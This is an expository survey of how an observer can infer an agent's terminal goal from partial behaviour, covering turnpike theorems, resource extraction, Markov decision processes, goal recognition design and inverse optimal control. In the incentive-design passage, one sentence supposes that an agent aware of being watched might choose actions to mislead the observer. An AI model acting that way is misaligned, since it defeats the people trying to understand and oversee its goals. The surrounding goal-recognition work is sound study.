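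An observer who doesn't know a planner's horizon may be unable to infer its final goal. A planner who must leave half its stock after 23 years extracts exactly like one who plans for ever and means to leave nothing, because the second planner also has half its stock left after 23 years. But a planner with no reserve always extracts at least ρS a year, where S is the current stock, and more if its deadline is near. So an observer who knows ρ and sees the planner extract x a year can conclude that it intends to leave at least S − x/ρ, whatever its horizon. With a stock of 100, extraction of 1.5 a year and ρ = 0.03, this minimum is 50.

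The trace also depends on the planner wanting to spread its consumption. *Hotelling Rule*, a teaching note from ISEG, the Lisbon economics school, treats an owner who sells the resource at the market price by a fixed date. The present value of the shadow price is again constant, so the price must rise at the rate of interest r, as P(t) = P(0)e^(rt). The owner then earns the same present value whenever it sells. An owner who wants to keep half could sell the other half in the first year or the last, so an observer could not infer that goal from the pace of sales alone.

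### When a terminal total sets the middle of the path

Trélat's *Linear turnpike theorem* (2020) covers a more general class of problems, of which oil is one example. It adds a second group of variables, y, to an ordinary control problem. These variables affect neither the running cost nor how anything moves, but the agent must bring them from y₀ to y₁ at time T. Position is a typical example, since a car's fuel consumption on a flat road depends on its speed, not its position. A driver who must cover 300 kilometres in three hours will drive at about 100 kilometres an hour for most of the way, so an observer can learn something about the destination from the speed.

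Because nothing depends on y, its shadow price is constant. The turnpike is the optimal steady state among those where y changes at the average rate (y₁ − y₀)/T. If the agent doesn't care where y ends, the shadow price is zero and the turnpike is the ordinary one.

Trélat's example adds a meter, y = ∫x dt, to the one-stock problem. The agent still minimizes ∫(x² + u²)dt with dx/dt = u, but must also make y equal y₁ at the final time T. This requirement keeps x near y₁/T in the middle of the plan instead of near 0. Trélat also requires x to go from 1 to 2, which affects only the two ends. An observer can therefore see the terminal goal for y throughout the plan, but the one for x is almost invisible until late.

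Suppose x starts and ends at zero over a horizon of 20, and one agent aims for x to total +1 over that time while another aims for −1. Their values of x differ by 0.11 through the middle. In the earlier example, where the targets applied to x itself, the difference with 10 units to go was 0.00009. With the same noise (σ = 0.01), an observer now collects three nats of evidence within the first 0.6 units of time, rather than near the end as in the earlier example.

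Lengthening the horizon gradually weakens this trace. Over 200 units, the same two totals imply values of x that differ by 0.01, and the observer needs about 7.4 units to collect three nats. If the required totals grow in proportion to the horizon, the difference does not shrink. The general theorem is less informative than the example about small differences in totals. It locates x only to within an error of order 1/T, plus the usual exponential terms at the two ends, and two agents whose totals differ by a fixed amount have turnpikes only about 1/T apart.

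The oil problem fits this pattern once discounting is removed. As ρ approaches zero, extraction approaches (S₀ − S_T)/T, the amount available divided by the time. Discounting shifts extraction earlier, but the terminal condition still scales the rate at every date.

### Differences that the agent inherited

Some lasting differences do not come from goals. Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control*, dropped the usual assumption that the agent can steer the whole system. They split the system into a part that the controls can reach and a part that evolves by itself. If the uncontrolled part decays to zero, it has no lasting effect. If some of its components stay constant, the agent settles at a steady state that depends on their initial values. If some components start at nonzero values and grow or oscillate, no steady turnpike exists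 for that agent.

A reservoir keeper illustrates the middle case. The water level x, measured from a safe mark, rises with a constant inflow a and falls through natural drainage and pumping at rate u, so dx/dt = a − x − u. The keeper wants to minimise ∫(x² + u²)dt. In the steady state, the keeper pumps at a/2 and the level stays at a/2. Two keepers with identical goals but inflows of 1 and 3 therefore have permanently different pumping rates and water levels. An observer who couldn't see the inflow might suppose that the keeper with the larger inflow minds high water less.

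Sun and Yuan's agents have no terminal goal, so the permanent differences in their model come only from the starting point. Irreversible acts make it harder to infer goals from lasting differences. An owner's choice whether to fell an ancient forest may reveal what that owner wants, but once trees are felled, every later owner has to start with what remains. Any forest still standing may therefore reflect a previous owner's goals more than the present owner's.

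### Which resources are informative

The most informative resources are those that the agent can replace only slowly or not at all, and that few goals require keeping. Using them would also help with most other goals, so leaving them alone involves a sacrifice.

Machine tools, steel and electricity meet almost none of these criteria. Nearly every long plan needs more of them early on, and a planner can convert or expand their production later, so their rapid accumulation reveals very little about a final goal.

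Resources that adjust slowly come in between. Someone who wants 100-year-old oaks at the end of a plan must plant them at least 100 years earlier, however cheap the acorns are. Increasing the penalty on changes in the one-stock problem likewise lets an observer identify the target earlier. Traces may also last longer than usual in some oscillating systems, for which *Polynomial Turnpike Property for a Class of Infinite-Dimensional Oscillating Systems* (2026) proves only a polynomial upper bound on the distance from the turnpike.

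Whether a resource is irreplaceable can depend on how much of it is left. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) considers a stock that renews itself above a tipping point but, in the extreme case, not at all below it. An observer learns little about a terminal goal from a large fish population, because the planner can let the fish recover before the end. In the extreme case, fish below the tipping point are as irreplaceable as oil, so the planner's use of them can reveal more about that goal. But a planner who fishes the stock down to the tipping point and then takes only the regrowth may simply want fish to eat, since this policy serves nearly every goal that benefits from food.

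The number of goals that require a reserve matters as much as its permanence. Suppose one candidate goal in 100 requires a particular marble quarry to remain intact, and agents with this goal always spare it. If one in 20 of the other agents would also spare it, seeing the quarry intact raises the probability of that goal from 1 percent to 17 percent. If only one in 1,000 would, the probability rises to 91 percent. An agent with no use for marble also leaves the quarry alone, so sparing it is much stronger evidence if the agent needs marble and makes the extra effort to get it elsewhere.

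### Caution, enjoyment and option value

An agent may also draw on a useful stock sparingly without wanting to keep it at the end. It may be patient, enjoy having the stock, be unsure how much there is, or be waiting to learn what the stock is worth. Any of these can produce the same initial restraint as a terminal goal. Later behavior often differs, as the table shows for planners with logarithmic utility, a stock of 100 and a very long horizon. The discount rate is 3 percent except for the more patient planner.

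| Planner | Extraction at the start | After 20 years | Left in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to use everything | 3.0 | 1.65 | 0 |
| Must leave half | 1.5 | 0.82 | 50 |
| More patient (ρ = 1.5%) | 1.5 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Enjoys the unextracted stock | 1.5 | 1.29 | 0 |
| Knows only that at least 50 exists | 1.5 | 0.82 | 50, unless it learns more |

Patience is fairly easy to rule out. Extraction falls by 1.5 percent a year under the patient planner and by 3 percent under the planner with a reserve. If the yearly figures have a random error of 10 percent, an observer who knows that one of these two descriptions is right needs about nine years of data to collect three nats of evidence.

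The fourth planner gets some satisfaction every year from the stock still in the ground, as people do from an unspoilt landscape, so the stock's shadow price in present value starts high and then falls. For the planner in the table, extraction initially declines by only 0.6 percent a year. *Optimal Growth, Resource Amenities and the Preservation of Natural Environments* (Krautkraemer, 1985) finds that such amenity values raise the initial price of the resource, which is consistent with this early restraint. These values do not necessarily lead to permanent preservation. The paper's conditions for that are stricter than those in earlier work, and growing consumption with falling commodity prices is not enough. With logarithmic utility, the fourth planner eventually uses up the whole stock, because once extraction is low enough, extracting a little more is always worth more than leaving it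 in the ground.

Uncertainty about the size of the stock can look even more like a reserve. In *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, Kumar (2005) studied planners who learn the size of a stock only when it runs out. Suppose utility is the square root of extraction, the discount rate is 3 percent, and the size of the stock is exponentially distributed. The best plan is then to extract a constant amount each year, 3 percent of the expected stock, until nothing is left. A planner who knew that the stock equalled its expected size would start at 6 percent, or at 3 percent if it had to leave half. The uncertain planner therefore starts at the same rate as the planner with the reserve. But when the size is known, extraction falls by 6 percent a year. After ten years, the uncertain planner extracts 1.8 times as much as the planner with the reserve, and after about 11.6 years it extracts more than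 even the planner who knows the size and has no reserve.

Kumar proved a general version of this result. If utility is extraction raised to a power between 0 and 1, and the risk that the next unit exhausts the stock either always rises or always falls with the amount already taken, then uncertainty makes extraction more cautious for at most a finite initial phase, so restraint that lasts longer needs another explanation.

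The result does not cover logarithmic utility, which matters for the last planner in the table. Running out would be infinitely bad for this planner, so it never plans to extract more than the 50 units it is sure of. Until one of them learns something new, it behaves the same as the planner that must leave half. An observer could tell them apart only after a survey confirmed all 100 units. The cautious planner would then double its extraction, while the planner that must leave half would continue as before.

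Waiting for information can also justify sparing a stock of known size. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. It exists only when there is uncertainty and a chance to learn. Suppose that flooding a valley for a dam now yields 1 this decade and 5 in the next. Keeping the valley yields nothing this decade and either 10 or 0 in the next, with equal probability. If the planner can't learn which, it floods the valley now and gets 6, because keeping it yields only 5 on average. If it will learn the valley's value before the next decade, it can wait and then either keep the valley for 10 or flood it for 5, which yields 7.5 on average. The planner therefore spares the valley for a decade even though it has no attachment to it.

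Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two measures that economists often confuse. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the planner preserves the valley, here 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the other measure for investment decisions. It is the net value of preservation when learning is possible, here 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, and this planner waits only if it is positive. If flooding now were worth 8 instead of 6, the net value would be −0.5 and the planner would not wait, even though the quasi-option value would still be 2.5. An observer who saw it wait anyway would have some evidence of another motive.

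The observer gets the best evidence after the planner learns the valley's value. If the valley turns out to be worth 10, every planner in the example keeps it, and the observer learns nothing. If it turns out to be worth 0, a planner that was only waiting floods it, while one whose final goal requires the valley still keeps it. The test fails if there is always more to learn, especially if the planner is unsure what it will want later. It may then keep sparing the valley to preserve its options, without yet having a final goal for the observer to infer.

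## When goals leave no trace until a fixed date

An agent can follow the optimal plan for a definite final goal and reveal nothing about that goal until shortly before the end. In the smooth problems discussed earlier, the trace of a terminal goal was weaker the more time remained, but it was never zero. Other problems have an exact turnpike, meaning that optimal behaviour is identical for different terminal goals until a fixed time before the end. Until then, better instruments and more observations can't help identify the goal.

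### Machines that copy themselves

A planner owns machines that never wear out. Each machine can either build new machines at a rate of *a* per year or make a durable good, such as bicycles, at a rate of *b* per year. The planner wants as many bicycles as possible at time *T* and doesn't care how many machines are left.

In a short time dt, a machine with τ years left can make either b dt bicycles or a dt new machines, each of which can make bτ bicycles before the end. Building machines is therefore better if abτ > b, which means τ > 1/a. With more time left, the new machines could also build machines, which increases the advantage of building machines first. So the planner makes only machines until 1/a years before the end, and then only bicycles.

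The productivity b cancels out, so a planner who wants shoes switches on the same day as one who wants bicycles, even if a machine can make a hundred times as many shoes. If the growth rate a is 0.5 a year, both switch two years before the end. On a 20-year plan, each planner first spends 18 years multiplying its machines about 8,100-fold. Even in the last two years, an observer can tell the planners apart only by seeing what the machines are making, because both stocks of machines stop growing on the same day.

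The switching date does depend on how well the good keeps. If the good decays at rate δ, a unit made with τ years to go counts for only e^(−δτ) at the end, and a machine that makes the good from then on contributes b(1 − e^(−δτ))/δ. The planner switches when a times this contribution equals b e^(−δτ), which gives

τ = ln(1 + δ/a)/δ.

As δ approaches zero, this approaches 1/a. With a = 0.5, a planner who wants a good with δ = 0.5 switches 1.4 years before the end, and one who wants a very perishable good with δ = 5 switches less than six months before. An observer who knows the deadline and sees only machine-building with 1.5 years to go can therefore rule out bicycles and shoes. The planner must want either the machines themselves or something that loses at least 30 percent of its quantity a year.

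This evidence assumes that the planner switches at the best time. A planner who wants bicycles and switches 1.8 or 2.2 years before the end, instead of two, ends up with only about half a percent fewer bicycles. A switch date that is off by a few months may therefore reflect slight carelessness.

The trace is exactly zero because returns are constant. Each machine does whichever job is worth more, so a small change in shadow prices affects the assignment only if it reverses the ranking. With diminishing returns, the trace is no longer zero. If the output of bicycles is proportional to the square root of the number of machines making them, the first few machines are extremely productive, so the planner assigns a tiny share of its stock to bicycles from the first day. With a = 0.5 and a long time to go, that share shrinks by a factor of about 1.65 for each additional year remaining.

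### Finite decision problems

A much larger class of problems has the same property. In a finite Markov decision process, an agent is always in one of finitely many states and chooses among finitely many actions. The state s and the action u determine an immediate reward r(s, u) and the probability P(j | s, u) that the next state is j. The agent multiplies rewards by a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, for each step it has to wait. At the end it also receives a terminal reward V₀(s) that depends on the final state. This is its terminal goal. The best value it can expect with k + 1 steps to go follows from the best value with k steps to go:

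V_(k+1)(s) = max over u of [ r(s, u) + β Σⱼ P(j | s, u) V_k(j) ].

In 1968, Shapiro's *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* proved that if the horizon is long enough, any action that is best now is also best for an agent with no final date. The paper also gave an upper bound on the horizon length required.

Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a short proof that if each state has a single best action when there is no final date, the agent must take that action until a limited number of steps remain, whatever its terminal reward. V∞ is the value function with no final date, and V_k is the value function with k steps left. With no final date, choosing a wrong action once and acting optimally afterwards lowers the value by at least Δ, which is positive because there are only finitely many states and actions. Each step back from the end multiplies the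 largest difference between V_k and V∞ by at most the discount factor β. Once the difference is below Δ/2 in every state, it is too small to make a wrong action optimal.

Suppose β is 0.9, Δ is 0.1, and V₀ differs from V∞ by at most 10. Then 0.9^k × 10 falls below 0.05 when k reaches 51, so any trace of the goal can appear only in roughly the last 50 steps, whether the plan has 100 steps or a million. The limit depends on how much the agent cares about the end, and rises to about 94 steps if the difference can be as large as 1,000. An observer with a finite list of candidate goals can use the largest limit on the list, but no single limit covers every conceivable terminal reward.

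Before that point, each possible sequence of states and actions has the same probability under all the candidate goals, so the observer's odds between the goals don't change. The agents' valuations still differ, though the difference fades as it does in the smooth problems. Someone who could inspect those valuations might identify the goal much earlier than someone who only watches the actions.

The limit can also be much shorter than the discount factor suggests. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* points out that how quickly the best actions settle depends on the differences in value between states, since adding the same amount to every state's value changes no decision. Suppose β is 0.99 and at each step there is a 10 percent chance that an accident sends the agent back to the same starting state, whatever it is doing. The influence of the terminal reward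 on decisions then shrinks by about 11 percent per step instead of 1 percent, because an accident is increasingly likely to erase any advantage the agent gains now.

Without discounting, the theorem needs an extra condition. Piunovskiy requires that when enough steps remain, one more step adds nearly the same value in every state. This holds, for example, if the agent has a positive chance of being in one particular state after a fixed number of steps, wherever it starts and whatever it does. If the condition fails, the best first action may keep changing as the horizon grows.

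### How long the last stretch can be

The turnpike integer is the smallest number N such that, with N or more steps to go, every best action is also best for an agent with no final date. Lewis and Paul studied how it varies with the discount factor in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2019). It is finite for each discount factor, but except in some exceptional problems, it grows without bound near certain values, which they call a taboo set.

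*Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs* (Feinberg and He, 2025) extends the theory to agents with terminal rewards, which can change the turnpike integer. One of its examples shows why the integer can grow. An agent chooses once between investing, which costs 1 now and pays 1 at every later step, and borrowing, which pays 1 now and costs 1 at every later step. With no final date, investing is better if the discount factor β is above 0.5. With n steps to go and no terminal reward, it is better only if βⁿ < 2β − 1. When β is close to 0.5, the two options are worth almost the same, so even a distant deadline can change which is better. The table gives the smallest number of remaining steps at and above which the agent always invests, first without a terminal reward and then with a penalty of 10 for ending as an investor.

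| Discount factor | No terminal reward | Penalty of 10 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.51 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.501 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.500001 | 19 | 21 |

With a discount factor of 0.501, agents with and without the penalty both invest when eleven steps remain. With ten steps to go, the agent with the penalty borrows while the other still invests, so the choice reveals the goal.

Very patient agents can reveal a goal much earlier. In another of Feinberg and He's examples, the agent chooses between a steady income, 0.75 now and 0.5 at every later step, and an alternating one of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. With no final date, the alternating income is slightly better. With an even number of steps to go, the alternating income ends on a zero, and a patient agent may prefer the steady one. If the discount factor is 0.99, this happens for every even horizon up to 526. If the agent with 526 steps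 to go also receives a terminal reward equal to what its income would have paid on the next step, which is 1 for the alternating income and 0.5 for the steady one, it switches to the alternating income. A difference of half a unit at the end therefore changes its choice 526 steps earlier. An agent that chooses the wrong income loses only about 0.3 percent of the total with 100 steps to go, and far less with 526.

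Such cases are rare in one sense. Feinberg and He show that the set of best policies changes at only finitely many discount factors, and that terminal rewards don't affect these values. The turnpike integer is bounded on any closed range of discount factors below 1 that excludes them. For sufficiently impatient agents, it is at most the number of states. But an observer with only a rough estimate of the agent's discount factor may not know whether it is near one of the exceptional values. Lewis and Paul give the same warning about using a single estimate of the discount factor to choose a planning horizon.

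### Ties

If two actions are equally good for an agent with no final date, the theorem implies only that the agent will take one of them. Which one it takes can then depend on the terminal goal. Piunovskiy notes that one of the two may be wrong at every horizon.

Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms and can never leave it. Both rooms give a reward of 1 per step, and the agent gets a small terminal reward if it ends in the left one. It goes left on the first step even if the end is 10,000 steps away, because the terminal reward is the only difference between the rooms. If it could switch rooms without losing any reward, it could wait until the last step to go left and do equally well. A tie in per-step reward therefore forces the agent to reveal its goal early only if it can't correct its choice later without losing much reward.

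The choice of machines can also reveal the goal early. Suppose there are two types of machine. Each copies only itself, and both copy at the same rate, but only the first can make bicycles and only the second can make shoes. A planner who wants bicycles builds only the first type from the beginning. An observer can therefore infer the goal from the first day's production, although the economy grows equally fast under either goal.

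A small difference in reward can break an exact tie between the rooms. Suppose the right-hand room gives 0.001 more reward per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and the terminal reward for ending on the left is 1. The agent still goes left if the horizon is 238 steps or less. With a longer horizon, the extra reward per step outweighs the discounted terminal reward, and the agent goes right like the other agents.

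### Worst-case distinctiveness

Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI that studies how programs can find sequences of actions, directly measure how long an agent's goal can stay hidden. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) defines the worst-case distinctiveness of an environment as the length of the longest sequence of actions that begins an optimal plan for at least two candidate goals. This is the largest number of steps an optimal agent can take without revealing its goal.

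Their example is an airport hall, which *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) models as a grid of five columns and five rows. A passenger starts in the middle of the bottom row and heads for one of the two top corners, one for domestic flights and the other for international. Each step moves the passenger one cell up, down or sideways. Either corner is six steps away, four up and two sideways, in any order. The passenger can start with the four steps up, which fit both destinations. The fifth step must be to the left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If the hall were 400 rows longer, the passenger could hide the destination for 404 steps but would still have to reveal it two steps before arriving.

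The passenger does not have to hide the destination, because all shortest routes are equally good. Of the 15 shortest routes to each corner, five begin with a sideways step, which reveals the destination, and only one goes straight up for four steps, the worst case for an observer. A passenger who picks one of the 15 at random takes an average of 1.33 steps before turning. The worst case therefore overstates how long an observer would usually have to wait, but it is the right measure if the observer needs a guarantee.

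Checking every route is impractical in large environments, so Keren and colleagues turn the calculation into an ordinary planning problem. Two imaginary agents start together, each with its own goal, and every step they take together counts as slightly less than a full step. A standard planning program then finds the combined plan with the lowest total, in which the agents stay together for as long as possible. The reduction must be small enough that neither agent gains by leaving its own shortest route. In the airport, any reduction below one sixth of a step works. With more than two goals, the program repeats the calculation for each pair.

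*New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) later adapted worst-case distinctiveness to actions with random outcomes, as in a Markov decision process, by using the expected number of steps. *WoRD* (2026), which presents a method for inferring where a moving agent is heading, still uses the measure and notes that optimal plans for different goals may share a long beginning when it is large.

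### Changing the environment

An observer who controls the environment can make an agent's goal detectable earlier. In the airport, a single barrier blocking the first step up forces the passenger to start left or right. This reduces the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0, and each corner is still six steps away. Keren and colleagues look for changes of this kind, which remove as few actions as possible without lengthening the shortest plan for any goal.

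The same method can protect privacy. Pozanco and colleagues find that removing four moves is enough to make every passenger's first four steps uninformative. One way is to block every upward step into the top row except the one in the middle column. Anyone who turns earlier then has to come back to that column, so every shortest route goes straight up.

The single barrier works only if passengers take no unnecessary steps. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) also considers passengers who may take up to two extra steps. Without a barrier, they can reach the middle of the top row after six steps and still get to either corner in a total of eight, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 6. It stays at 6 with the single barrier, because a passenger can walk around it and return to the middle column. Three barriers reduce it to 0. If the observer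 can't see some cells, even an optimal passenger may go one step further before revealing their goal, despite the barrier. Adding a sensor next to the entrance removes this delay.

People depart from optimal behaviour in systematic ways as well as at random, for example by giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) allow for these systematic departures in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*. They train a neural network to predict the worst-case distinctiveness from the layout and a model of the agent's behaviour, then use it to search for better layouts. In experiments with human participants, the redesigned layouts made goals easier to recognise.

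An observer can also use incentives instead of barriers. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies how to choose incentives that make different types of agent behave more differently. In the example of the two rooms, the right-hand room gave 0.001 more reward per step, which hid the terminal goal on long horizons. An observer can restore the tie by adding 0.001 per step to the reward in the left room. An agent that wants to end on the left then goes left on the first step, however long the horizon, while one that wants to end on the right goes right. The added reward has to be almost exact, because at 0.002 per step every agent with a long enough horizon goes left. The agent must also not know that someone is watching, or it may choose a room to mislead the observer.

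## Recovering an objective from part of a path

Engineers call the problem of working backwards from a measured path to an objective inverse optimal control, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. An observer knows how the stocks respond to the agent's actions, assumes that the agent acts optimally, and looks for an objective under which the observed actions would be best. The observer can often infer the agent's running preferences from a short, accurate record, but the terminal goal is much harder to recover. Some objectives are indistinguishable even to an observer who sees everything the agent does.

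### What a short segment reveals

Consider a version of the one-stock problem with separate periods. In period k the agent changes the stock by u_k, so x_(k+1) = x_k + u_k, and it pays q x² + w u². The observer doesn't know the weights q and w. On an optimal path, the agent can't gain by moving slightly further in one period and undoing this in the next. That change affects only the two moves and the stock between them, so the costs balance when

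q/w = (u_(k+1) − u_k) / x_(k+1).

If the stock falls from 100 to 38.2 and then to 14.6, the moves are −61.8 and −23.6, and q/w is 1. Three readings are enough to find this ratio, whatever the horizon or the target. The observer can't recover q and w separately, because doubling both doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations*, extended this reasoning to any number of stocks and to nonlinear systems. They assume that the running cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as x² and u². A segment of l steps, starting at time t, then gives a set of linear equations,

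H(t, l) [ω; λ] = 0,

where ω lists the weights and λ lists the shadow prices of the stocks just after the segment. The observer calculates H, called the recovery matrix, from the observed path, the dynamics and the list of features. The shadow prices stand in for everything the agent will do after the segment, so the observer needs to know neither the horizon nor the terminal goal.

With r features and n stocks, the equations have r + n unknowns. The overall scale of the unknowns is arbitrary, so the observer needs only r + n − 1 independent equations, a requirement called the rank condition. When it holds, all solutions are multiples of one another, and the observer knows the weights up to a common factor. Otherwise, weights in different proportions may explain the segment equally well. Each step adds one equation per control, so with m controls the observer needs at least (r + n − 1)/m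 steps.

Jin and colleagues first tested the method on a linear system with two stocks, one control and three features, over a plan of 50 steps. It recovered the weights from four steps, the minimum possible. They compared it with an older method that treats the segment as the whole plan, which is equivalent to setting λ to zero. The older method needed about 30 steps when the segment started at the beginning of the path. When the segment started at step 2 or step 40, the older method succeeded only if the segment reached the end of the plan. An observer who ignores the agent's future therefore also misjudges its running preferences.

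### Why the middle of a path is uninformative

Near a steady state, both the stock and the change in speed approach zero, so the formula for q/w becomes a ratio of two small numbers. Suppose the true ratio is 1 and the observer's figures for the stock and the change in speed may each be off by up to 0.001. When the stock is 1, the estimate lies between 0.998 and 1.002. When the stock is 0.01, it lies between 0.82 and 1.22. An agent resting at exactly zero satisfies the equation for every ratio, so watching it for longer doesn't help. An observer can infer running preferences from the position of a turnpike, as with patience, but here the turnpike is at zero for all positive weights.

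With several stocks, information can disappear well before the path looks still. In the linear test, one of the two shrinking modes falls to 87 percent of its size at each step and the other to 15 percent. After 28 steps the second mode has shrunk by a factor of about 10²³ and is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register beside the first. The two stocks then repeat the same pattern at an ever smaller scale, so each new equation almost duplicates the previous ones.

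Jin and colleagues' results show the effect. They added an irrelevant fourth feature, which raised the minimum to five steps. A segment that began at step 28 needed about nine steps to satisfy the rank condition, and one that began at step 30 needed about seven, so both satisfied it at around step 37 of 50. By then, the approaching end of the plan had probably introduced a growing mode just large enough to register numerically.

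Their second test used a simulated robot arm with two joints, which swings from one fixed position to another in about a second while minimising a weighted sum of squares and products of the joint torques. Here they added random errors to the record and had the algorithm determine how long a segment it needed. The segments averaged 8 percent of the path when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.00001, 34 percent at 0.01 and 70 percent at 0.1. The estimated weights were wrong by less than 1 percent on average, although these averages include only successful attempts. Segments from the beginning or end of the movement could be shorter than those from its smooth middle.

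### Where the terminal goal enters

The weights that Jin and colleagues recover describe running preferences. In the robot test, the arm's final position is a separate condition that the algorithm doesn't try to infer. The goal affects the equations only through λ. An observer who has estimated the weights and λ could run the equations forward and find where the agent would be at each possible deadline.

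Small errors grow quickly in such a forecast. In the continuous one-stock problem, an error of 0.001 in the agent's speed becomes an error of 0.01 in the predicted stock after 3 units of time, 0.07 after 5 units and 11 after 10. A forecast 10 units ahead therefore cannot distinguish a target of +1 from a target of −1. This is another form of the earlier noise problem, because extrapolating a trace that grows exponentially towards the end also magnifies any error in measuring it.

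Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, recover the terminal cost directly. Their agent minimises

x(T)ᵀ F x(T) + ∫₀ᵀ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt, with dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where the matrix F describes how much the agent minds its final position. The optimal action is u(t) = K(t)x(t), where the feedback matrix K(t) gives the agent's response to each possible state at time t. K(t) equals −R⁻¹BᵀP(t), and P(t) solves a differential equation that ends at P(T) = F. At the last moment, K therefore depends directly on the terminal cost.

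Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows K(t) over the whole plan. If the observer also knows R, and the agent can steer every part of the system, then either of Q and F uniquely determines the other. When both are unknown, the problem generally has many solutions, though the paper gives a condition under which it has only one. If the agent can't steer part of the system, the observer may never be able to recover some of its preferences. For example, an agent might care a great deal about the weather, but its actions wouldn't reveal this if it couldn't influence the weather and didn't need to adapt to it.

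The formulas for F use K and its derivatives at time T, which an early observer has not yet seen. In the one-stock problem with Q = R = 1, an agent with F = 0 ends with K = 0, and one with F = 3 ends with K = −3. Ten time units before the end, their values of K differ by only about 6×10⁻⁹.

Even a complete record of one path usually isn't enough to determine K, because K describes the agent's response to every state and the record shows only its responses to the states it was in. With n stocks, the observer would need n runs from sufficiently different starting points, all with the same objective and horizon. Binder's economy of 71 sectors would require 71 such runs.

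The form of the objective also matters, because an agent can hold the same preference as a terminal goal or as a running one. Suppose one agent incurs a penalty of c x(T)² at the end, while another incurs a penalty of 2cxu per unit of time. Since u is the rate at which x changes, 2xu is the rate at which x² changes, and the second agent's total penalty is c(x(T)² − x(0)²). The two totals differ by c x(0)², which neither agent can influence, so the agents behave identically in every situation. Likewise, without discounting, a planner who wants lathes at the end can't be distinguished from one who gains satisfaction from each lathe it acquires and loses as much for each one it gives up.

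Cao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by leaving products of x and u out of the running cost. Jean and Maslovskaya (2018), in *Inverse optimal control problem*, focus on uniqueness. They are motivated by the study of human movement, where physiologists often assume that people minimise some cost and want to know which one. For finite-horizon linear-quadratic problems, they define a standard class of costs. Within this class, either only one cost fits the data or the problem has a special structure that helps to reconstruct the cost.

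### What a savings rule says about utility

Economists have studied the same problem in growth theory. A savings function gives the amount a planner saves at each level of capital. Kurz (1969), in *On the Inverse Optimal Problem*, asked which utility functions could make a given savings function optimal.

In the earlier growth model, with its original technology, a discount rate of 3 percent and no final date, a planner whose dislike of uneven consumption is θ = 4.8 saves 20.8 percent of output at every level of capital. A household that saves 20.8 percent out of habit, without any plan, follows the same path. An observer could correctly calculate the objective that fits this household and still be wrong to think that the household pursues it.

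Chang (1988), in *The Inverse Optimal Problem*, solved a version of the problem with random shocks to growth by turning the search for a utility function into a differential equation. A solution exists for any production function with a finite slope at zero, as long as saving starts from zero, rises steeply at first and eventually levels off.

Chang also showed that a well-known result does not carry over to continuous time. In a standard discrete-time model, a planner with logarithmic utility (θ = 1) consumes a fixed share of output. In the continuous-time example above, the planner with a fixed saving rate has θ = 4.8. An observer who saw the fixed rate and inferred from the textbook result that θ = 1 would greatly underestimate the planner's dislike of uneven consumption.

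*Rationalizing Policy Functions by Dynamic Optimization* (Mitra and Sorger, 1999) proves the most general result, that every Lipschitz continuous policy function is optimal for some problem with convex constraints and a concave objective, the usual assumptions in economics. A policy function gives the next stock for each current stock. It is Lipschitz continuous if the slope between any two of its points stays within a fixed limit, which rules out jumps and infinitely steep sections.

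The rule x′ = 4x(1 − x), for stocks between 0 and 1, is a standard example of chaos and meets this condition. It takes a stock of 0.3 to 0.84, then 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. Some well-behaved objective makes this sequence the best possible plan, though an observer might conclude that nobody was in control. So if an observer considers every concave objective, hardly any smooth behaviour is evidence that the agent isn't optimising.

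The theorem guarantees at least one objective, but others are often easy to find. Suppose an agent closes half the gap between its stock and 100 each period. It might be balancing a penalty for the gap against a penalty for moving, or it might like closing half the gap and lose satisfaction whenever it does anything else. Both objectives are concave, and no observation of the stock could distinguish them.

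### Restricting the candidates

Observers can infer more about an agent's objective if they limit the candidates. In the constant-saving example, suppose the observer knows the technology and knows that utility has the form c^(1−θ)/(1−θ). A constant saving rate is then possible only if it equals 1/θ, so θ = 4.8, and the steady state gives a discount rate of 3 percent. If the household is optimising, only one objective in this family fits.

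An observer who knows how patient an agent is can rule out many policy functions. Consider a smooth problem with one stock, where the agent's payoff has strictly diminishing returns and its discount factor is β. Near an interior steady state, the conditions for an optimal path allow two growth factors for small departures, and the two factors multiply to 1/β. The optimal path follows the smaller one, so departures can't grow by more than a factor of 1/√β per period. A rule that doubles them each period can be optimal only if β is at most 1/4. If β is 0.97, departures can grow by at most about 1.5 percent per period, so the observer can exclude the chaotic rule.

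Jin and colleagues restrict the candidate objectives by choosing a list of features. If the list contains everything the agent cares about, the method gives any irrelevant feature a weight of zero once the segment is long enough. Longer lists need more data. In the robot test, with errors of 0.001, the average segment needed grew from 12 percent of the path with the three correct features to 46 percent with twelve. If the list includes two versions of the same feature, such as u² and 2u², the rank condition can never hold, because the observer can't tell how to divide the weight between them. If the list omits something that matters, usually no set of weights will fit a long enough segment, which at least gives the observer a sign that the list is incomplete.

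A short list of possible terminal goals, such as shoes and electricity, also removes most of the ambiguity, but it doesn't increase the difference between the predicted paths. The list therefore helps most where the trace is already strong, as with a reserve of oil, and least in the middle of a long approach to a final mix of goods.

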